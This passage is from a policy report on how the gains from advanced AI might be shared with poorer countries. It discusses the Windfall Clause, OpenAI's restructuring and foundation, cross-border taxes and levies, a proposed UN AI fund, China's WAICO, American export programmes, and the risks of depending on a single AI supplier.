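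No company has ever earned that much. When the proposal was written, only the oil company Saudi Aramco made enough to owe anything. Apple earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, so it would now owe about $130 million. A company nine times as profitable as Apple would still give away less than 1 per cent of its profit, because the 20 per cent rate starts only at $1.2 trillion. The small payments are meant to get companies used to paying before the sums become large.

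### Could directors legally sign it?

Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where courts usually let directors give to charity if the gift is reasonable and might help the company, for example by winning goodwill. To judge whether a gift is reasonable, the courts look to a tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of their taxable income.

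A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. It would then owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost in 2019, discounted for the delay and the low odds, is about $650 million. For comparison, the most generous American corporate donor of 2015 gave $447 million in cash. They also compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been excessive pay for a small company, but they were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

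This argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. If the same company had a 10 per cent chance of a windfall and only ten years to wait for it, the cost by the same calculation would be about $170 billion. A court might still accept that, but shareholders would have a much better reason to sue. The clause is therefore easiest to defend for the companies least likely to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that companies will be less willing to sign once they can foresee a windfall. No leading developer is known to have signed.

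### Could a company escape paying?

A company that had agreed to share its AI profits might try to avoid paying by booking them in a subsidiary that never signed the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. The company might instead pay the money out to shareholders first, but the law generally forbids dividends that leave a company unable to meet its debts. It might also sell its AI to a company outside the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would itself count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

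That last reply assumes the seller waits until the AI is obviously valuable. If a few insiders saw the windfall coming, they could split off the AI business while its price was still well below the threshold and give shareholders stock in the new company.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, suggests that a company might do better to break the contract than to pay. Courts award damages for losses that both sides could have expected, and a judge might dismiss a future share of the world economy as "remote speculation". Suppose our company owes $251 billion and thinks there is an even chance that a court will make it pay. Refusing to pay would then cost it about $125 billion on average, plus legal fees. The analysis suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or promising shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing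 to order a company to hand over something unique. The company could still insist on experts who doubt that AI will ever be so profitable.

Even a sound contract may fail to bind a company that earns 2% of the world's income and can hire almost any lawyer or lobby any government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause could make chief executives more powerful. If the head of an AI company chooses which good causes get the money, winning the race would give that person a fortune and a vast fund for political projects. Rivals with different politics would then have more reason to hurry. O'Keefe and colleagues propose outside checks on spending and sketch arrangements in which the money goes to separate bodies. But someone has to set up those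 bodies, so the objection is still a good reason to name the recipients in the contract.

Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would let companies pay in shares that rank below those of new investors, so that signing would not make it harder to raise money. They admit that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it still distorted investment.

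### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI came closest to trying the idea. It started as a non-profit and created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit.

The cap was looser than it sounded. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they had fallen to single-digit multiples. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, which quotes that report, notes that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached 100 times their money once it was worth $300 billion. Later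 share sales would have diluted their stakes, but the cap was plausibly about to limit their returns.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and owned about 26 per cent of it, while Microsoft held 27 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

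Whether the foundation gained from exchanging its claim on returns above the investors' cap for a 26 per cent stake depends on how much OpenAI produces for its owners. OpenAI never published the total its investors could earn, but suppose it was $1 trillion. If the company produced $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing from its old claim, whereas its new stake would bring $130 billion. If the company produced $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and would get $2.6 trillion under the new ones, not counting any extra shares. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion.

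Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the non-profit gave up its claim to most of the company's profits, and complains that OpenAI did not say how many extra shares the non-profit might get. On these figures, he is right if OpenAI makes windfall profits, which is the case the cap was meant for. But the non-profit now has shares it could sell this decade, and the old promise had already been easy to change.

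By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion in assets, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of its assets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) adds that it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. Its first commitment is $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Kenyans have no right to cash or medicine from the foundation, though a new malaria drug could help them more than cash would.

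OpenAI's 2026 proposals were mostly about sharing profits within the United States. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) aims to ensure that "advanced AI benefits everyone". Its Public Wealth Fund would give a stake to "every citizen", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls the fund's mechanisms vague. In July OpenAI offered the US government 5 per cent of its shares, and there was talk of a fund to distribute the gains, according to УНН's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A fund for American citizens would give nothing to a user in Nairobi, although ChatGPT has a billion users around the world.

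### Taxing profits and taxing use

A government can tax a company without its consent, but only if the company is within the government's jurisdiction. Under the usual rules, a company that sells online to Kenyans from California owes Kenya little or no tax on its profits. In 2021 more than 130 countries negotiating through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to change this for the largest multinationals. Countries where a company had customers would share the right to tax a quarter of its profit above 10 per cent of revenue.

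Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $40 billion on revenue of $100 billion. Its profit above 10 per cent of revenue is $30 billion, and other countries could tax a quarter of that, or $7.5 billion. A country with 1 per cent of the company's sales could tax $75 million, and at a rate of 30 per cent it would collect $22.5 million. Because each country's share depends on its share of sales, countries where most people use free chatbots would get very little.

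They have received nothing so far. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, because the ratification rules gave weight to the countries where the big companies are based. Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Countries that acted alone also came under pressure. Canada dropped its own tax on digital services in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

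Kulkarni and Ajay (2025), in *Algorithmic Value and Global Fiscal Coordination*, want governments to agree on where AI creates value, how much of it to tax, and who should manage the money. They acknowledge that this would mean revising existing tax treaties and creating an international body to settle disputes. The failure of the OECD deal suggests that such an agreement would take many years and that the United States might not join.

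Governments have had more success with a small tax that needs no treaty. In 2006 France began adding €1 to €40 to the price of air tickets to help pay for medicines in poor countries. A few other countries, including Chile and South Korea, adopted similar levies. Much of the money went to Unitaid, which works to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to get. France alone raised more than €1 billion in about seven years. It could do this because it taxed passengers leaving its own airports, and few people would fly from another country to save a few euros.

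A similar levy on AI would tax its use. If a group of rich countries added $1 a month to every paid AI subscription sold there, 50 million subscriptions would bring in $600 million a year. Governments could also charge businesses by the token. Customers would probably bear much of the cost, so the levy would not really redistribute the companies' profits. A poor country trying to get more of its people online would have little reason to tax its own users this way. The United States might retaliate, as it did against Canada, though a levy that also applied to Chinese and European services would be harder to attack as discrimination. Most countries never adopted the air-ticket levy, so an AI levy would probably also start with only a few countries.

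### Funds and shares

Governments could instead pay into a multilateral fund from their ordinary budgets. They have done this for decades to protect the ozone layer, and the UN has proposed a fund for AI. This avoids having to decide which profits come from AI, but governments have to renew their pledges every few years. Companies could contribute too, but voluntary contributions may be small, as they have been for the nearly empty Cali Fund.

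A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would not need new contributions every year. Norway and Alaska already invest oil money for public benefit, but Norway's fund serves Norwegians and Alaska's pays dividends only to Alaskans. An international fund that held $100 billion in AI shares and paid out 3 per cent a year would have $3 billion to spend annually. That is less than $4 for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, so the fund would need to be far larger or choose its projects carefully.

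O'Keefe and colleagues see several obstacles to a fund that tries to give the public control as well as money. Boards often resist any buyer who acquires 10 or 15 per cent of the votes, competition authorities might object to one owner of several rivals, and Alphabet's structure prevents outsiders from buying control. Non-voting shares would avoid most of these obstacles, but then the fund could not stop a company from changing the terms.

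One of three sketched proposals for distributing AI profits is a Windfall Trust, which would work roughly like a basic income. A non-profit of the same name now studies how to share the gains from AI and has published an atlas of possible policies. It can help governments compare these policies but has no power to collect money.

| Route | Who collects | Who can block it | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
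| Windfall Clause | A body named in the contract | Companies, by not signing or by breaking it | Anyone the contract names |
| Tax on multinationals' profits | Governments where customers live | The United States, in the OECD version | The governments that collect it |
| Levy on AI use | Each government that adopts it | That government; others by retaliating | Whoever it chooses, including people abroad |
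| Multilateral fund | An international body | Any large donor, by not paying | Governments and approved projects |
| Publicly held shares | The fund that owns them | Companies that won't sell; governments that seize shares | The fund's beneficiaries |
| A trust paying individuals | The trust | Whoever finances it; governments that refuse it entry | People directly |

### Should the money go to governments or individuals?

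Governments can buy things that individuals can't, such as power lines and vaccination campaigns. They also have a claim to decide how their countries develop. But a minister can steal a large transfer from abroad or spend it on supporters. A government that relies on foreign money also depends less on its own taxpayers and may not listen to them as much.

Some of the best evidence for paying people directly comes from western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, with no conditions, to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied the programme in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*. They chose at random which of 653 villages would take part. In some areas two-thirds of the villages got money, and in others only one-third did, so the researchers could compare the areas to see how the money affected neighbours who had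 received none.

Recipients spent more and bought more assets, and so did their neighbours, because recipients did much of their shopping nearby. Local prices hardly rose. Many shopkeepers and craftsmen had been short of customers, so they could sell more without hiring many people or buying new equipment. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given raised the local economy's output by about $2.50. This estimate of the multiplier is imprecise, but the study makes it hard to argue that the cash merely pushed up prices or helped recipients at their neighbours' expense.

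On that scale, the $251 billion from our imaginary company could give $1,000 to 250 million households, which is probably enough to reach everyone in extreme poverty in a single year. The multiplier might then be lower, because the Kenyan villages could draw on goods and workers from nearby areas that had received no money, while a whole country would have to import more or pay higher prices if everyone spent more at once.

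Cash is not always the best use of shared AI profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities, which found that preventing malaria did more good per dollar than giving cash. A household given $1,000 also cannot buy a reliable electricity grid. A fund could reasonably pay for a few such things through governments and give the rest to individuals. If a government stole its part, the fund could pay only individuals in that country. It would still need the government's permission to operate there, and some way to reach people without phones or identity papers.

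### Owning early or taxing later

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, think the Windfall Clause and basic income come too late. By the time a few companies are rich enough to trigger them, those companies may be powerful enough to avoid paying, and workers who are no longer needed will have little to bargain with. The same worry undermines promises between rival states. Huang and Manning prefer predistribution, or giving people skills, infrastructure and assets before AI becomes so valuable. They cite the American GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education and helped them buy homes. They expect the worst inequality to arise between countries.

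The strength of this argument is that the world's poor could buy a much larger part of the AI industry before a boom than after it. But somebody has to pay for the shares today, without knowing which ones will be worth having. If the country of 20 million people put its $60 million into AI shares and they rose tenfold, each citizen would own $30 worth. If they fell by 80 per cent, each would own 60 cents' worth, and the country would have gone without the clinics or power lines it could have built.

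Poor people who are given shares in AI companies may have to sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply because they needed money, and insiders ended up with much of the industry. A fund that holds the shares for everyone and pays out only the income would prevent this, but would give people less say over their own property.

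One advantage of a later tax is that the government already knows which companies have succeeded. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many redistribution policies for a future in which AI can do all essential work. They conclude that nearly all income would then go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, and that lasting help would require either giving everyone some of that capital or taxing it to pay for a basic income. They think either would work, but a country that hosts few chips can do neither on its own, because it has little capital to hand out or tax and the owners of foreign AI take their income abroad.

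Early ownership is therefore worth most to countries that will never be able to tax the AI companies that succeed. The United States can wait because its companies are headquartered there and it can tax them later, at least if its government stays stronger than they are. Malawi needs early shares in foreign companies, or a treaty that lets it tax them. It can't afford many shares, so richer countries or the companies themselves would have to pay for them.

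### Why most schemes stop at the border

Only governments can tax, and they answer to their own voters. O'Keefe and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer sharing profits through a private contract, since a company can send money anywhere without a parliament's approval. But companies also depend on their home government for permits, contracts and export licences, so an American developer has much more to gain from offering shares to the US government than to Malawi's.

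Sharing with the whole world also makes each share very small. At the end of 2025, 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $27 billion. Divided equally, that is roughly $80 per American, which might be just enough to attract voters, but only about $3 per person worldwide.

If a tenth of that stake went to very poor people abroad, each American would lose about $8, and the resulting $2.7 billion could pay for 2.7 million transfers of the size that GiveDirectly made in Kenya.

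## What are governments and the UN offering now?

As of December 2026, governments are mostly offering training, products and membership of new organisations, and they have delivered little of it. None of their main offers would send AI profits abroad. The UN has a design for a fund but no known donors. China has founded an organisation, but no other country was known to have ratified it by early November. The United States has invited its companies to propose AI exports for the government to promote, but it keeps the power to block those exports.

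### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024, experts advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". They had found no existing fund with the size and mandate to do this. Governments took up the idea cautiously that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options", which ruled out compulsory payments before anyone had designed the fund.

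Guterres set out a design for the fund the following July in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few people with AI skills, and usually no government AI strategy. Tier 4 countries build leading models. The fund would mainly help tier 0 countries reach tier 1, where a university or ministry has some basic compute and people are trying out AI in clinics, schools or farming. Guterres thought $1 billion to $3 billion could do this for a group of countries within two to four years.

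The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year. At $3 an hour per chip, $1 million of that would rent 38 advanced chips for a year, and the rest could pay for teachers and engineers. With that money, a country could adapt open-weight models to its own languages, but not train a large model from scratch.

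Other donors have announced much larger sums. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment. Guterres pointed out that several such funds had been announced without an identified source of money, and that many serve only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

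Guterres suggested several ways to raise money for the UN fund, including donations from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. This would raise $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion in transactions. He cited the air-ticket levy that finances Unitaid as a model. Passengers have to pay that levy, but technology companies could decline to donate, as most companies have with the Cali Fund.

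Governments could also issue bonds, as they have for the vaccine alliance Gavi. Donors sign legally binding pledges to pay over the next 10 to 20 years, investors lend money against those pledges, and Gavi can spend it immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres thought AI bonds would suit data centres. They make more sense for power lines and buildings than for chips, which would be obsolete long before donors finished paying for them.

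Creditors could also cancel a country's debts if its government spends the same amount on AI. This helps a government that would otherwise have repaid the money. But a government that was never going to repay $20 million would have to find $20 million for AI, perhaps by taking it from schools or clinics.

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). He also welcomed a new network through which governments would exchange help with AI skills and resources (South Asian Herald, 2026). No government is publicly known to have pledged money to the fund. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister was still backing it as a proposal.

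That same month the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reports. That is a third of what the UN is seeking. The foundation decides how to spend its own money, whereas Guterres would give recipients' representatives seats on his fund's steering committee, alongside donors and UN agencies.

### What countries asked for at the UN

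Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The dialogue cannot make binding rules. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, its co-chairs wrote that countries need to move beyond access and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI. Cheap subscriptions to AI services would do little to build that capacity.

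At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix's collection of the statements shows that poorer countries want different things. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. India defended every nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice-president objected to the emphasis on danger, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

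Pakistan was more open to slowing down. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If governments limited large training runs to the companies that already had the best models, latecomers would stay behind for as long as the limit lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognised five nuclear powers and closed the list. A pause would be easier for Pakistan to accept if it came with access to existing models and a date for reviewing who may train new ones.

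South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that nobody would miss out on AI's fundamental benefits. He linked it to a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" with AI-based health care, social security and housing. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI systems need, so it could be a useful supplier to countries that want an alternative to the United States and China. The hub is only a proposal, and its value would depend largely on whether other countries could run its services themselves.

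The United States rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position does not rule out a voluntary fund, but it makes the United States unlikely to accept a UN body with power over access to American models soon.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

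Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. By August 2026 it had 37 members, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, but not India or any EU country.

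On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members and China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

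Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. The organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help them build skills, coordinate standards, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. None of these functions includes a duty to transfer technology, so a Chinese company could sell a hospital system to Zambia through the matching service and keep its methods secret.

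Members will pay annual contributions based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which include a special class for the least developed countries. The council, on which all members sit, will set the amounts later. It can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as this does not distort the organisation's purposes. Members can leave after giving a year's notice.

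China has no veto under the voting rules. The council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 could meet and 18 of them could pass a decision against China's wishes. But the other members would have little reason to outvote China on anything it cared about, because the headquarters is in Shanghai and China has most of the technology they want. Magliveras worries more about what happens if few countries ratify. With three members, two could meet and make the decisions, which would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

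China has made some promises that are more specific than those in the agreement. President Xi Jinping announced AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO so far mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. If she is right, not all of WAICO's future projects should be counted as extra help.

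Training can also give the provider influence. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 expects China to use training, standards and networks of officials to make state control of information seem normal. An official from Laos might return from Shanghai with useful skills and also with China's view of how to censor a chatbot, even if no contract mentioned censorship.

The most useful thing China offers today is the strong open-weight models that its companies began releasing before WAICO. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, describes these releases as a strategy to make Chinese open-weight models the global default and take customers from American companies. She adds that China's developers may struggle to make money because companies can hardly charge much for a model that anyone can run. The developers may therefore eventually stop releasing their best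 models openly.

### American exports and American controls

The Biden administration's "AI Diffusion" rule of January 2025 was a plan to spread American AI, but only as far and as fast as the United States considered safe. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

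The limit would hardly have affected the poorest countries, which need far fewer chips and mostly lack the money to buy them. India could have reached the limit fairly soon, given its planned public stock of GPUs and the chips its companies buy. Chip companies and several governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of it was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

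Two months later, President Trump ordered a programme to promote AI exports. Groups of companies offer what officials call the full American AI "stack". Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* describes this as chips and servers, data systems, models, security software and cloud services. Officials also want to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026.

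The approved groups get faster reviews of their export licences and priority for federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. American officials will also present the groups' packages to foreign governments. Foreign buyers still have to pay, but cheaper credit and quicker licences could bring them AI sooner than the market would. The programme could therefore count as benefit-sharing under Dennis and colleagues' broad definition, although it is closer to diffusion.

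A full package suits a government with few engineers, because one group of companies is responsible for making everything work. It also makes switching suppliers harder. A health ministry that buys its servers, patient database and AI model together may be unable to replace the model without moving the records and retraining the staff. Under UNCTAD's draft code, suppliers would have explained each part of a package separately. A ministry can ask for that now, and for the right to replace any one part.

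The Commerce Department, which promotes these exports, also issued the June 2026 order restricting foreign use of Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June it allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State Department or a trade official cannot give a foreign hospital much reassurance if neither has to be consulted.

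### India's voluntary charter

Dozens of governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of India's February 2026 summit. The declaration includes a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encourages wider access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary, which helps to explain how two rivals could endorse it. It does not specify any chips, money or models for either country to supply.

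India's proposed Maitri platform would be more concrete, but it is also voluntary. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar told the General Assembly in September that AI would be "very much part of our partnership agenda with the global South". India buys much of its own AI from abroad, so it understands dependence but can't promise others a complete supply.

### The offers compared

| Offer and its state in late 2026 | What others would get | Who is eligible | Conditions | Who can withdraw it | Closest idea |
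|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund (proposed) | Money for basic skills, compute, data and models | The least-equipped countries first | An approved plan, with some payments tied to results | Donors | Benefit-sharing, with some technology transfer |
| WAICO (not in force in early November) | Training, contact with suppliers, joint open-source work | Any state the council admits | An annual contribution | China, for whatever it supplies | Diffusion, with some technology transfer |
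| Chinese open-weight models (available) | Models to run and adapt | Anyone with enough computing power | The terms of each licence | Nobody, once downloaded; companies can stop releasing new ones | Diffusion and technology transfer |
| American AI Exports Program (78 applications) | Chips, models and services for sale, perhaps with credit | "Trusted partners" | Payment and, where required, an export licence | The seller or the US government | Diffusion |
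| American access list for Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Use of a restricted model | Named organisations | US government approval and Anthropic's terms | The US government or Anthropic | Non-proliferation |
| India's charter and Maitri (voluntary; Maitri proposed) | Shared compute, data and models | Countries that choose to take part | Each adopts the parts it wants | Whoever supplies the resource | Diffusion, with some technology transfer |
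| South Korea's hub (proposed) | AI-based public services | Every country, in principle | Not yet settled | South Korea and other suppliers | Benefit-sharing |
| Gates Foundation pledge ($1 billion) | Money to improve access | Projects the foundation chooses | The foundation's terms | The foundation | Benefit-sharing |

No recipient could go to court to demand any of these benefits today, except under a contract it had signed with a supplier.

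### How suppliers can use dependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a government can use a commercial network as a weapon. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or to shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

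Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure and then European law, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. The banks had joined SWIFT because it was convenient, and by the time they were cut off, it was too late to build another network.

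An AI service that runs on a company's own servers can give the company's home government two kinds of power over foreign users. A court or security agency may be able to demand records of what a foreign ministry has asked, and the government can order the company to stop serving that ministry. The June 2026 order was about security and did not single out a particular country, but another administration could use the same power in a trade dispute. The possibility alone might make a country whose tax office depended on an American model more careful about how it voted at the UN.

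Open-weight models are much harder to use in this way, but a ministry that runs one still needs foreign chips and will eventually want a newer model.

Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit-sharing to strengthen the United States and China for a related reason. They compare it to foreign aid, which rich countries have long used to win influence, but think AI could change the world order more because medium-sized powers supply less of it. A government that dislikes the terms of American aid can ask Japan, Germany or Norway, but one that wants a frontier model has few suppliers besides the United States and China. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that poorer countries will miss out on AI's benefits in the short term and on decisions about governing it in the long term.

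Wiaterek and Snoeij also warned in April 2025 that campaigning for benefit-sharing in Washington carries a risk. Officials may listen if campaigners argue that it will strengthen American leadership. But officials who accept that argument will design the programme for that purpose, and the plan may no longer include independence for the recipients. The export programme has since partly confirmed this warning. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, wants the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration.

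### Playing suppliers against each other

A self-interested offer can still benefit the recipient. A nurse in Cameroon who learns to use an AI tool in a Chinese training course gains a skill, whatever China hoped to achieve. Competition between suppliers can also give recipients more than either supplier would have offered alone.

India used Cold War rivalry to get foreign help building steelworks in the 1950s. The Soviet Union agreed to help build a state steelworks at Bhilai on cheap credit. West German companies built another at Rourkela, and a British group built a third at Durgapur. When the United States would not finance a fourth at Bokaro in the 1960s, the Soviet Union took over the project. Each supplier wanted influence or business, but India gained steelworks and thousands of trained engineers. India already had experienced steelmakers and a large market, so a much smaller country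 might not have done as well.

Buyers of AI could gain a lot from competition between suppliers. Suppose an AI service for hospitals is worth $100 million a year to a country and costs $30 million a year to provide. A supplier with no competitors could charge almost $100 million. If two suppliers offer the same service, competition should push the price towards $30 million, and the country would keep most of the $70 million difference.

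That advantage shrinks once the country has chosen a supplier. If moving records and retraining staff would cost $50 million, the supplier could add almost that much in total charges before switching became worthwhile. It might ask for a political favour instead. The best time to bargain is therefore before signing, and the most valuable terms are often routine ones, such as a standard data format and a right to export the data.

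WAICO leaves room for this sort of bargaining. Chinese officials say members remain free to work with others and joining will not put unnecessary limits on their AI development, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Kenya could send officials to Shanghai for training and still buy American cloud services. Blablová thinks China may now look like the steadier supplier, because American policy on access has changed quickly. The United States would then have a reason to offer better terms.

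Suppliers can respond by demanding exclusivity. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, in 2024, American officials pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies, and it did. The Emirates got access to American technology but gave up some of their ability to threaten to switch suppliers. They could bargain hard because they had money, energy and a location the Americans cared about.

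Most poor countries have much less to offer. Neither the United States nor China is likely to compete hard for a small island state with no minerals and few customers, though each may want its vote at the UN. These countries would gain the most from the UN fund, because its money would go first to places where markets are least likely to supply AI. Competition also won't persuade a supplier to release something it considers too dangerous. If both the United States and China withheld a model that could help design pathogens, a country could not get it by asking one and then the other.

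The argument from competition therefore weakens Wiaterek and Snoeij's case but does not defeat it, because rival offers can leave a country both better off and more dependent. Whether the country should accept an offer depends mostly on what it would lose if the supplier later changed its mind, and on whether it can reduce that loss in advance.

### Could anyone guarantee access?

An international agreement could provide the enforceable guarantees of access that the T7 has asked for. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), researchers at New York University propose one international framework with annexes that governments could negotiate separately. It would link common tests for frontier models to fairer access and technical help, which would give poorer countries something in return for accepting safety rules. However,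 an annex would have to be more precise than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American position at the Security Council suggests that such an agreement is a long way off.

A contract with a company is easier to get. It could require a year's notice before the service ends, limits on price increases, and help moving to another supplier. But a government order such as the one in June 2026 can override these promises. The company would say that the law forbade it to continue, and a court would probably accept that. Compensation might pay some of the bills, but it would not restore the hospital's software.

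A local copy of a model would protect the hospital better, provided that the company installed it before any dispute and its government had already licensed the export. American officials are unlikely to license the export of a model they consider dangerous, but they would have less reason to refuse an older one. A country could also keep an open-weight model as a backup.

Such a reserve costs money even when nobody needs it. Suppose a health ministry spends $1 million a year on machines and engineers to run a backup. The June order kept Fable 5 out of use for over two weeks. If an 18-day interruption cost the country's hospitals $500,000 a day, they would lose $9 million, or an average of $1.8 million a year if this happened once every five years. A backup that prevented two-thirds of that loss would save $1.2 million a year, slightly more than it cost. If interruptions came only once every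 ten years, the backup would cost more than it saved, unless the engineers did other useful work the rest of the time.

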